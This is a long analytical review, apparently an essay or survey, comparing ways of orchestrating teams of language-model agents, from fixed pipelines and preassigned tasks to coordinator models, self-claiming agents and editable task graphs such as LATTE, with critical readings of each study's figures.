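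Workflows may not need elaborate structures. *WorkflowOps* (2026) uses learned patterns of which agents work well in succession to design a workflow for each question. On a mixed set of coding, mathematics and reading questions, workflows with branches passed 89.0%, only about 2 points more than plain sequences. On a harder set, the two were within a point of each other. MetaAgent, the strongest competing system, passed 75.1% of the mixed set but did better than WorkflowOps on the reading questions, where the right steps are harder to specify in advance.

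### The COBOL experiment

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) tried to change only what controls the steps. The task was to translate programs into Python from COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still depend on but fewer and fewer programmers know.

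Lwin and Kumar ran their system, ATLAS, in two versions. In the fixed version, code applied the model's edits, validated the result and ran the tests, always in the same order. If one way of applying an edit failed, the program tried the next from a fixed list. In the model-run version, the language model chose the tools and their order, and decided how to repair failures and when to stop. They kept everything else the same: the model and its settings, the prompts, the source programs, the time limits, and six tools for tasks such as reading files and running commands.

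The programs came from a standard test suite of 382 COBOL programs, which average about 1,200 lines in the set they evaluated. Lwin and Kumar ran each program several times and calculated four measures, then averaged each over all programs:

- Accuracy is the share of tests on which the translation gives the same output as the original.
- Success rate is the share of runs that finish without an error and pass every test.
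- The 5th percentile is the accuracy that only the worst 5% of a program's runs fall below.
- The worst tenth is the mean accuracy of the worst 10% of a program's runs.

| Model | Control | Accuracy | Success rate | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| | Model | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
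| | Model | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Fixed | 0.961 | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| | Model | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.934 |

For all three models, model control produced more perfect translations, but fixed control had slightly higher accuracy because its failed runs were more accurate. A successful run has an accuracy of 1, so the average accuracy of the failed runs can be calculated from the overall accuracy and the success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is 1 − 0.034/0.098, or about 65%, under fixed control and about 56% under model control. The figures are 66% and 43% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and 70% and 55% for Grok Code Fast 1.

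Lwin and Kumar conclude that fixed control also makes results less variable, but the evidence for this is weak. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the worst tenth of results is 0.013 below the mean under both kinds of control, so fixed control's worst case is better only because its average is better. Only Grok Code Fast 1 shows much difference in spread, with gaps of 0.018 and 0.024.

The paper does not state how many times each program ran, and it gives no significance test or margin of error. If each program counted once and the two versions were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of roughly 0.02 in the success rate. The observed differences are 0.016, 0.027 and 0.034. Using the same programs for both versions makes the comparison more precise, but the published figures are not enough to calculate by how much. The difference favors the same version for all three models,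 which would happen one time in four if there were no real difference. The test counts also contain errors. The passes listed by module add up to 9,084 for fixed control and 9,029 for model control, but the printed totals are 9,006 and 8,986. For the largest module, the fixed version's translations passed 4,390 tests, although the original programs had only 4,369. I wouldn't put much weight on differences of a few thousandths in accuracy.

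The difference in cost is much too large to be this kind of accident. For the two largest modules, model control often needed between 1.75 and 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, while fixed control needed about 400,000 to 700,000. For one of these modules, each success cost more than $140 under model control and about $40 under fixed control.

Using these savings to run the pipeline three times and keep the best result probably wouldn't help much, because mostly the same programs seem to fail every time. If different programs failed at random on each run, the worst tenth of runs would be far below 0.95. It might be better to run the pipeline on every program and give only the ones that fail to a model-run loop. Lwin and Kumar suggest future designs along these lines, with fixed control by default and limited intervention by the model, but they did not test one.

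ATLAS has only one agent, so the experiment tests control flow but does not directly test cooperation. No agent had to divide work, wait for another or reconcile two versions of a file. The task also suits a pipeline unusually well, because a thorough set of tests already exists and the stages hardly vary. The model-run version had to use the same prompts as the fixed one, which keeps the comparison clean, but a developer would normally tune such a loop, as Anthropic did with its rules about effort.

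*StructureClaw* (2026) offers similar evidence from structural engineering, using orchestration designed for that field to direct agents through tasks. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, had comparable success but needed more tool calls and more time. The paper also tested its own system with only generic guidance. This version produced a model of the structure in 87.0% of 1,350 attempts but completed the task correctly in only 22.0%. It differed from the full system in routing, guidance and validation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of control.

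### Where choosing step by step has won

*AgentOrch* (2026) compares two ways for language models to carry out standard operating procedures, which are written instructions for routine jobs. In the first, the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. In the second, the model writes a complete workflow before it sees the details of any case, and the workflow then runs without further calls to a model. The procedures, tools and scoring were the same for both, and every model tested was more accurate when it chose step by step.

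The COBOL experiment tested a different kind of fixed workflow, so the two results may not conflict. Lwin and Kumar wrote their own pipeline for a process they understood, and a model still wrote the code inside it. In *AgentOrch*, a model wrote the workflow, and no model was available to interpret cases the workflow did not cover. The result therefore partly measures how well models write workflows. The advantage of working step by step varied a lot between generations of models. Larger models were not consistently better at writing workflows in advance, but newer generations generally were, so the advantage may shrink.

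Letting a model choose the next step ought to work best on open-ended tasks, where nobody can list the steps beforehand, but the evidence there is weaker. *AgentOrch* used set procedures, Anthropic did not test its team of agents against a pipeline, and Puppeteer's advantage in writing software came from a comparison of whole systems. A fair test would give a good hand-written pipeline and a well-tuned model-controlled loop the same agents and token budget.

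### How teams with preset roles fail

Average scores don't show what goes wrong inside a team. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular frameworks for building teams of language models. They included MetaGPT and ChatDev, where the developers give each agent a role in an imaginary software company. Six expert annotators read records of the agents at work on more than 200 tasks. In its later version, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* bases its categories on 150 records and supplies a dataset of more than 1,600. It distinguishes 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

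| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent departs from its task or role, repeats a finished step, loses earlier conversation, or has no condition for stopping |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask for clarification, drifts off the task, or ignores what another agent told it |
| Checking the result | Nobody checks the work properly, or the check itself is wrong |

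Some of these are control failures that ordinary code can prevent. A program that counts its stages will not repeat one by mistake, and it can limit the length of a run. It is much harder to write code that detects when an agent has ignored good advice.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that had to estimate the probability of an event. It failed even though every stage ran in the right order. The later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the pipeline produced a confident estimate anyway. In another case from the same experiment, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

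The taxonomy can't show that preset roles cause more failures than other arrangements, because Cemri and colleagues did not run the same tasks with the same models under adaptive control. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* uses their categories to describe errors in adaptive teams, so the categories are not limited to teams with preset roles.

They don't fit every team, however. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that keep their information private, as they might if they worked for different people. Three of the older failures (lost conversation history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) have no counterpart there because they require a shared process. But there are new failures. An agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or the discovery may depend on how someone worded a description.

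## Assigning tasks in advance or letting agents claim them

The COBOL experiment had only one agent, so nobody had to divide up the tasks. In a team, tasks can be preassigned, meaning someone gives each agent a list before the run, or self-claimed, meaning the agents take tasks as they go. Engineers faced a similar choice when they began to spread one computation over many computers, and researchers have started to test whether the engineers' lessons apply to teams of language models.

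### Agents as computers on a network

A distributed system is a group of computers that work on one job and coordinate by sending messages. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) list four properties that teams of language models share with such systems. Each agent keeps its own record of the work and sees only part of the whole, agents learn about the rest through messages, several agents work at the same time, and any of them can fail.

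In the engineer's coding team, the reader agent and the writer agent both rely on the shared data structure. If the writer agent renames a field, the reader agent will write code for the old name until it gets a message or opens the file again. This is a consistency conflict, which arises when agents act on different or outdated versions of shared work.

The tests need both the reader and the writer, so a slow reader agent delays them even if every other agent has finished. A slow team member that holds up the others is called a straggler. Some distributed systems deal with stragglers by also giving the late task to a second computer and using whichever result arrives first.

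### How much time extra agents can save

Some work has to happen in sequence, and extra workers can't shorten it. Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, gives the resulting limit on speed:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that can proceed in parallel, s is the number of computers or agents, and S is how many times faster the team is than one agent.

| Parallel share of the work | Two agents | Five agents | Unlimited agents |
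|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

The formula allows no time for messages, waiting or mistakes, so one would expect a real team to do worse.

It also assumes that the other agents stop during the sequential part, which is often untrue. Suppose that each of the five parts of the engineer's job takes an hour. The data structure, the reader and the tests must be done one after another, so the job takes at least three hours. One agent would need five hours, so no team can be more than 5/3 (about 1.67) times as fast. Two agents can reach this limit if the second builds the writer during the second hour and writes the documentation during the third.

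### Twenty functions and up to five agents

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested both ways of assigning tasks on three coding jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data, and a program for drawing graphics. Each job consisted of twenty short functions, each with its own file, exact specification and set of tests.

The researchers varied how many of the functions formed a chain in which each depended on the one before. The chain had 2 functions in the parallel version, 10 in the mixed version and 16 in the serial version, and the remaining functions were independent, so p was 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Each team had one to five agents and used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

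A run went in rounds:

1. Each agent receives a list of all twenty tasks, with the status and owner of each.
2. All the agents reply at the same time, naming actions such as claiming a task, editing a file, running the tests or marking a task complete.
3. A program carries out the actions and updates the list.

In the first experiment, a program assigned every task before the run. It gave each chain to a single agent and dealt out the other functions in turn. In the second experiment, the agents claimed tasks themselves and could discuss who should do what. The table gives medians over all runs:

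| Measure | Preassigned | Self-claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests during the run | 4 | 19 |
| Straggler gap in each round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A typical self-claiming team was therefore slower than one agent working alone. These teams also sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which agents communicated but completed no work.

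Many of the failed tests came from consistency conflicts. Agents edited the same file at once, replaced files a teammate had already written, or started on a function before the ones it needed existed. In the first round of one run, three agents all claimed the same function for formatting numbers. Each had replied before it could see the other claims, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. The software locked a file while an agent was writing to it, but that can't stop a second agent from replacing the finished file.

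The count of failed tests probably overstates the difference in quality. Each test run covered the whole job, so some failures may have come from functions that nobody had written yet, and a team that tested more often would record more of these failures. The researchers also didn't check the final code, because the software accepted an agent's report that a task was complete. The speed results, however, probably make self-claiming look faster than it is. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that exceeded the limit on rounds and left out those that kept failing. All 91 repeats involved self-claiming teams, and 60 of them used GPT-5.2.

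As Amdahl's law predicts, preassigned teams gained most on the parallel jobs and very little on the serial ones. On the parallel jobs they were typically only 2.19 times as fast as one agent. This is significantly below the law's limit, although Claude's teams came close to it. The true limit was higher than the law's, because agents could write independent functions while one of them worked through the chain of dependent functions. If all functions take equally long, five agents can finish the parallel job five times as fast as one agent, the mixed job twice as fast and the serial job 1.25 times as fast.

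Extra agents cost money even when they have nothing to do. On the serial jobs, preassigned teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent but were only 1.13 times as fast. In one Gemini run on a mixed job, 45% of the replies achieved nothing. An agent that had finished its tasks kept reporting that it was idle, offering help and congratulating the teammate that still had work.

### Stragglers

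Self-claiming did better on only one measure in the table, the straggler gap, which is how much longer the slowest agent took to reply in a round than the average agent. According to Mieczkowski and colleagues, self-claiming agents could pick up unfinished tasks, while agents with fixed lists could not help a slow teammate. In preassigned teams, the median gap was 3.91 seconds on mixed jobs and 1.73 seconds on parallel ones. This fits their explanation, since a delay in a chain of tasks holds up every task after it.

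The measure is indirect, though, because it times replies and does not record whether anyone took over a slow agent's task. Self-claiming teams also saved only about a second per round, which did not make up for the time they lost through conflicts and idle rounds. The advantage could matter more in a job where one agent's task takes an hour longer than expected.

### What the preassigned teams had in their favour

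Mieczkowski and colleagues call teams with preassigned tasks centralized and teams whose agents claimed their own tasks decentralized, but no agent led the centralized teams. The researchers had designed all twenty functions and knew every dependency, and a simple program assigned the tasks without using any tokens. The experiment therefore shows what a good advance plan can achieve, but not that a model put in charge of the team would produce one.

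A model in that position would first have to discover the dependencies, and it might miss some. In the engineer's library, for example, the reader and the writer might both rely on an old date-handling routine without anyone noticing until one agent changed it. A plan that treated the two parts as independent would then cause the conflicts that preassignment is supposed to prevent.

The self-claiming teams were also at a disadvantage because all their agents chose at the same time, which made double claims almost inevitable. Better software could remove this problem. Only the preassigned teams had a rule that kept each chain of functions with one agent, so that agent could start the next function without waiting for a teammate to finish the previous one. Some of the difference in speed may come from that rule.

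A middle option is for a program to give the next available task to whichever agent is free. This would prevent two agents from claiming the same task, leave the agents nothing to negotiate, and let fast agents make up for slow ones. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest scheduling methods of this sort for future work but did not test one.

### Teams with a model in charge

The usual argument for a coordinator is that it reduces the number of communication channels. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 channels if every agent can message every other, but n if each communicates only with a separate coordinator. A coordinator therefore reduces the number from 10 to 5 for five agents, and from 190 to 20 for twenty. But it has to handle all the messages, so the whole team may wait for it, and its mistakes affect every agent.

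Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested teams with a language model as coordinator. The latest version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In a centralized team, a coordinator divides the task among the workers, checks their results and combines them.
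- In a decentralized team, the agents debate with one another over several rounds until they reach a joint answer.
- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and the software joins their answers without comparing them.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but the workers can also exchange some messages directly.

"Decentralized" has a different meaning here because the agents debate instead of claiming tasks from a list. The standard teams had three workers. Kim and colleagues gave a team the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer steps.

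The table gives the single agent's average score on five of the six tests and the relative change for three kinds of team:

| Test | One agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 0.522 | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
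| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

On the sixth test, which consisted of command-line tasks, a coordinator lowered the score from 0.344 to 0.278.

Records of the runs suggest why the results differ so much. A question about a company's finances divides naturally, so one agent can read the news, another can read the official filings, and a third can examine the effect on operations. In the Minecraft test, an agent has to make an object from materials it already has. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the object. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was necessary.

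Using a model as leader clearly succeeded only in financial analysis. Centralized teams averaged about 0.44 across all six tests, weighted equally, while single agents averaged 0.455. The tasks differ too much from the twenty functions to compare directly, but these results give no reason to expect that a model leader would generally match a plan written by people who know all the dependencies.

Kim and colleagues' main comparison can't show whether a coordinator saves messages, because three workers have three channels whether they talk to each other or through a coordinator. Centralized teams took slightly more turns than decentralized ones, averaging 27.7 against 26.1, while a single agent averaged 7.2. A larger team would better test the argument about channels.

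### Errors and predictions

The best-known figure from this research is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary for general readers, presents this as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. The latest version of the full study instead defines it as an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The increase in wrong answers is much smaller. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average and independent teams on 63.0%, which is 1.18 times as many. A coordinator that checks results may well be worth having, but the 17.2 figure exaggerates its benefit.

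Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents brings little benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This result held up best in their statistical checks. A team doesn't always help below that level, as the command-line test shows. The software repair and command-line tests used only 20 problems each, so individual scores could be off by about 20 percentage points.

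A formula fitted to the results correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations held back from the fitting. It was less accurate for models that were not used in the fitting. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on the web research test, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best, but a centralized or decentralized team beat them in all three cases. A developer can probably learn more by checking whether the task divides into separate parts than by using the formula.

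### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Agents that claim their own tasks have completed a much larger job than twenty functions. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents had no coordinator and could not message each other. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.

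To claim a task, an agent wrote a small file named after it and sent the file to a shared repository managed by Git, a program that tracks changes to code. If another agent had already claimed the task, Git forced the second agent to choose a different one. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code, merged the others' changes when it finished, and then removed its claim. According to UT Austin course slides on the experiment, other tools would also work, provided that each claim is atomic and the agents' files are kept separate. An atomic claim succeeds or fails as a single step, so two agents can't both find a task free and take it.

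This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. When the agents turned to the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes. The share of the work that could be done in parallel, p in Amdahl's law, had fallen almost to zero, so 16 agents were no better than one.

Carlini solved the problem by changing the task. He compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in the files that the new compiler had handled. Each agent had a different selection of files, so the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. A better way of claiming tasks would not have helped, because there had been only one task to claim.

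### Twenty agents and one shared file

Cursor, which makes programming software, had a much worse experience with self-claiming. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents that coordinated through one shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three would have.

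Cursor's agents may have fared differently from Carlini's partly because of what they had to lock. Carlini's agents claimed each task separately, so they competed only when they tried to claim the same one. Cursor's agents all needed the same file, so one agent that failed to release its lock could delay all the others.

Cursor then removed the locks and had the software reject any change based on an outdated version of the file. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes. A good claiming mechanism can prevent two agents from taking the same task without ensuring that any agent takes the difficult ones.

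A version that planned everything at the start also ran into trouble, according to Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*. It had to wait for its slowest worker and could not adjust when new problems appeared. In the final version, planning agents centrally split the work into tasks and revise their plans as results come in. Workers claim the tasks themselves and report back, and a planner doesn't know which worker will take a task.

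Cursor also dropped an agent that checked and combined the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Workers now resolve conflicts themselves, and the team tolerates a small, steady number of errors until a final clean-up. At its peak, this system recorded about 1,000 code changes per hour while building an experimental web browser. Neither Lin nor Carlini ran a controlled comparison on the same job. Cursor also changed models as well as team structures, so some of the improvement may have come from better models.

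## Fixed coordination rules with a plan the agents can change

Cursor ended up with planning agents that revise the plan as results come in. A developer can take this further by fixing the rules for changing a plan, such as who may add a task or take one over, and leaving the plan itself to the agents. The agents then decide more than staff do in a declarative workflow, where a designer lists the steps and staff choose their order. The approach is older than language models, and an early version directed simulated helicopters.

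### General rules of teamwork

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) described agents that flew attack helicopters in a military training simulator. A company of up to eight helicopters flew to a holding point and waited while one or two scouts inspected the position it would attack from. The developers first wrote a separate coordination plan for each situation they foresaw. For example, a scout had to tell the waiting helicopters when it had finished its inspection.

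This was enough for two or three pilots on simple missions. With more pilots and harder missions, the plans failed in ways the developers hadn't expected. When a scout crashed into a hillside, the rest of its company waited indefinitely for its message. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the others at the battle position. After every helicopter in one company had run out of ammunition, none of the agents concluded that the mission was over. The developers could add a plan for each failure only after seeing it, and the plans were hard to reuse elsewhere.

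Tambe's alternative, STEAM, consists of 283 rules about teamwork in general. They apply the theory of joint intentions, which Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had developed a few years earlier. Cohen and Levesque contrasted ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following signs, with a convoy, where drivers also share a goal. Agents with a joint intention have committed to completing an action together, and each believes the others have too. If one discovers that the team has reached its goal, or that the goal is impossible or no longer matters, it has to make sure the others know. Before leaving, a commander following this rule would have told its company that the engagement was over.

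STEAM turns the theory into a procedure:

1. The leader asks the team to commit to an activity, and repeats the request if it gets no answer.
2. The members confirm in turn, and the activity starts once all of them have confirmed.
3. A member that learns of a reason to end the activity tells the others, and they end it together.
4. If a member can't do its part, the others work out whether the activity can continue and, if necessary, look for a substitute.

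For the last step, the developers state how the members' roles combine. Scouting needs both the scouts and the helicopters that wait for them, so it fails if either group is missing. An attack can continue as long as one helicopter can still shoot. When an essential role becomes vacant, the agents look for a member with the right abilities and rule out any whose current role is just as essential. The substitute announces the change and drops its old role. If there is no substitute, the whole team gives up, so the other helicopters would have gone home after the scout crashed.

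Constant messages would be expensive, and in a war they could also give the team away. An agent therefore reports that an activity has ended only if

τ · C_m > C_c

where τ is the probability that its teammates don't already know, C_m is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and C_c is the cost of a message. Suppose a message costs 1 and there is a 10% chance that the others have missed something. If the confusion would cost 5, as with a landmark on the route, the expected loss is 0.5 and the agent stays silent. If it would cost 100, as with an enemy tank, the expected loss is 10 and the agent sends the message. STEAM itself used only low, medium and high values. In Tambe's tests, a team that always communicated sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six agents the attack simulation could no longer run in real time. A team that communicated very little got stuck on the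 way to the battle position.

The developers didn't have to write any new coordination rules for a second kind of mission, in which escorts protected transport helicopters. Simulated football used only 110 of the 283 rules, partly because the players often couldn't tell when a teammate had failed. Tambe reports that STEAM dealt with all the listed failures of the earlier helicopter teams, and that military experts judged its performance favourably in about ten exercises. He didn't measure how often teams with and without STEAM completed the same missions.

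STEAM's agents could change what they were doing, but only by choosing among activities the developers had written. When the experts asked for helicopters to avoid enemy vehicles on their route, the developers needed to add only one condition to make the team change course together, but they still had to write the evasive manoeuvres. A language model can describe a new task in a sentence and another can attempt it, so the plan can be much more open.

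### A task graph that the agents can edit

Engineers have long used task graphs to share a computation among many processors. Arrows in the graph show which subtasks must be finished before others can start. Some scheduling programs assign every task before the computation starts. Others let processors take tasks while it runs, for example by work stealing, in which a processor that has run out of work takes a waiting task from another's queue. In some systems the graph can grow during the computation, but programmers have to define the possible kinds of task beforehand.

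LATTE, a 2026 framework for teams of language models, removes this last restriction. One agent leads and the others are workers. The lead gets up to five turns to write an initial graph. During the run, software records the status of each task and which worker has it. A task is ready if it is still waiting for a worker and everything it depends on is done. In symbols, the set of ready tasks at time t is

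F_t = {v : v is pending, and every task that v depends on is done}

The agents can change the graph through seven operations:

| Operation | Who can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Lead or worker | Adds a task and names the existing tasks it must wait for |
| Assign | Lead | Gives a pending task to a worker |
| Claim | Worker | Takes a ready task that no other worker has |
| Complete | Worker | Marks the worker's own task as done |
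| Release | Lead | Takes an unfinished task away from its worker |
| Close | Lead | Marks a task as done when its worker has forgotten to report it |
| Verify | Lead | Adds a review of a finished task |

None of these operations is specific to programming, just as most of STEAM's rules were not about helicopters. The lead directs the team and runs tests but is not allowed to edit files.

LATTE's designers justify this division of labour with probability theory. Let G be a possible task graph and D everything the team has learned so far. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that G is the right graph is

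P(G | D) = P(D | G) · P(G) / P(D)

Calculating P(D) would require summing over every possible graph, and even five named tasks can form 29,281 graphs without a loop. But the lead can compare two graphs without calculating P(D), because it is the same for both. A worker can therefore suggest a change to the part of the graph it knows, and the lead only has to judge whether the new graph fits the evidence better than the old one. The designers don't claim that the agents calculate these probabilities.

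In this theoretical account, the lead accepts or rejects the workers' combined changes. In the published algorithm, the software applies the agents' changes in each round, and the lead can correct the graph later. Both versions use a single graph, and every change to it passes through one point.

### A new task and a stalled worker

The engineer's five coding agents could work this way, with one as lead and the others as workers A to D. The parts depend on one another as before, and the documentation also depends on the data structure.

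| What happens | Operations | Ready tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The lead plans the five parts | Discover | Data structure |
| A takes the data structure and finishes it | Claim, complete | Reader, writer, documentation |
| A takes the reader, B the writer and C the documentation | Claim | None |
| A finds that the library's old date routine can't handle the new format, and adds a repair | Discover | Date repair |
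| D, which had nothing to do, takes the repair | Claim | None |
| A, C and D finish their tasks | Complete | None |
| B has done nothing for four rounds, so the lead takes the writer away from it | Release | Writer |
| C takes the writer and finishes it | Claim, complete | Tests |

If two idle workers had claimed the repair in the same round, the software would have given it to the worker whose claim it processed first and sent the other an error message.

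The software used a heartbeat to detect that B had stalled. In distributed computing, a heartbeat is a regular signal that a machine is still working. LATTE counts the rounds in which a worker takes no action and alerts the lead after four. This wouldn't catch a worker that stays busy without making progress, although the lead might notice that the worker's task was still unfinished. The published algorithm has no such check on the lead and no operation for replacing it.

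In this run, D happened to finish the date repair before the tests became ready, but the graph did not guarantee that order. By the formal definitions, a new task can wait for existing tasks, but no operation makes an existing task wait for a new one. To be safe, the lead would have to add a second round of tests that depends on the repair. Reviews have the same problem, because according to the lead's instructions, later tasks wait until a review is finished, but the formal definition of "verify" adds no arrow from the review to those tasks.

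### The 300 trials

LATTE's designers compared five kinds of team on three tasks, with ten repetitions for each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. That makes 5 × 3 × 10 × 2 = 300 trials. Each team had five agents:

- A LATTE team had a lead and four workers.
- A team with a static graph had the same members, but the lead assigned every task at the start and nobody could change the graph afterwards.
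- A leader-worker team had no task graph, and the lead directed the others through messages.
- A decentralized team consisted of five equal agents that coordinated through messages.
- A MetaGPT team passed work along a fixed line. A product manager wrote requirements, an architect designed the files, a project manager listed the tasks, an engineer wrote the code, and a fifth agent tested it.

In the data analysis task, agents received 400 invented employee records with obscure column names and had to find three patterns the researchers had planted, such as the main predictor of who would leave the company. In the debugging task, they had to repair eight functions, each with one error, and could run all the tests as they worked. In the third task, they had to extend a text-processing library and add six modules without seeing the tests used to score them.

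The first four columns of figures give accuracy in per cent. The averages for tokens and time cover successful trials only.

| Team | All tasks | Data analysis | Debugging | Library | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80 | 96 | 100 | 40 | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| Static graph | 58 | 88 | 44 | 40 | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| Leader-worker | 70 | 94 | 90 | 23 | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Decentralized | 74 | 93 | 100 | 27 | 419,000 | 3.7 |
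| MetaGPT | 34 | 75 | 32 | 6 | 397,000 | 11.5 |

LATTE's advantage over the decentralized teams was not statistically significant for accuracy (p = 0.16) or time (p = 0.34), but LATTE clearly used fewer tokens, only about a third as many. Part of this saving probably came from avoiding conflicts. Agents overwrote one another's work an average of 35.4 times per trial in decentralized teams and 4.3 times in LATTE. The decentralized teams still repaired every bug, perhaps because they could see which tests were failing and try again. On tasks this short, the conflicts seem to have increased token use more than they reduced correctness.

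In the library task, whose parts were known in advance, teams with a task graph scored 40% whether or not they could change it, while leader-worker and decentralized teams scored less than 30%. A shared graph therefore seems to have helped even when the agents could not revise it. In debugging, decentralized teams had a perfect score without any graph, while teams with an unchangeable graph scored only 44%. Those teams could not add a task when a repair revealed another problem.

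LATTE's leads also planned less at the start. Their initial graphs had an average of 3.8 tasks, compared with 8.3 for the static graphs, and agents added more as they discovered what was needed. To recover from problems, leads released a task in 36% of trials and ordered a review in 19%, mostly in difficult trials. Tasks took an average of 39 seconds, compared with 76 seconds with a static graph. The slowest 5% of tasks took more than 130 seconds, compared with more than 294 seconds with a static graph.

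The comparison with the static graph changes several things at once. In the static teams, workers couldn't claim tasks, the lead couldn't reassign them, and the software called on all four workers every round, even if some had nothing to do. LATTE called on an agent only when it had work, which was about half the time. The static teams' workers were also told to add a follow-up task whenever tests still failed, but the software had disabled that action. Some of the gap between 58% and 80% may therefore come from a poorly adapted baseline.

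MetaGPT's score is also hard to interpret. LATTE's designers used MetaGPT's original 2023 code, in which the architect decides where the files go, and it did not always put them where the task required. The designers did not test a single agent working alone, although they acknowledge that LATTE's planning may not be worthwhile on short or simple jobs. All the trials were short, lasting a few minutes on average. The designers were also testing their own system. They leave open how LATTE would perform with larger teams, where a single lead might become a bottleneck.

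### Why preassigned tasks won in one experiment and lost in another

In the LATTE trials, decentralized teams were faster and more accurate than teams with a fixed assignment. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, in which teams with preassigned tasks were faster than teams whose agents claimed their own tasks.

The fixed plans in the earlier experiment came from researchers who knew every dependency among the twenty functions, but in the LATTE trials a model had to write the plan from only a description of the task. It could do this reasonably well for the library, but it couldn't know which patterns the employee data contained or what the agents would find as they fixed the bugs. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that fixed team structures work less well when the task or the agents' performance changes during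 the run.

LATTE also prevents the double claims and premature starts of the earlier experiment, because the software processes claims one at a time and offers only tasks that are ready. The agents don't need to negotiate, and this works as long as the graph is correct.

So if the engineer knows every dependency, she can probably assign the work in advance and avoid the overhead of a lead. If the agents are likely to discover new work, letting them add and claim tasks in one shared graph is safer. Neither experiment tested this directly, since nobody ran LATTE on the twenty functions or gave the static teams in the LATTE trials a plan written by the researchers.

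Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool, can use a similar design. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes a team with a lead, a shared task list that tracks dependencies, and teammates that claim more work when they finish. He adds that the tasks must be well defined, because agents told only to "build me an app" waste tokens and make little progress. For sequential work, edits to the same file and jobs with many dependencies, Anthropic recommends a single session or simple helper agents instead of a team.

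### How much of a procedure to prescribe

LATTE gives agents seven operations and lets them decide when to use each one. A developer could prescribe more, up to a complete algorithm for the agents to follow. In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat how much of an algorithm agents receive as a degree of autonomy, an idea they take from research on adjustable autonomy.

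They placed 16 agents in a network where each could exchange messages only with its neighbours, and gave them three problems:

- In colouring, each agent must choose a colour that none of its neighbours has.
- In matching, agents form pairs with their neighbours.
- In vertex cover, the agents must select some of their number so that every link in the network has a selected agent on at least one end.

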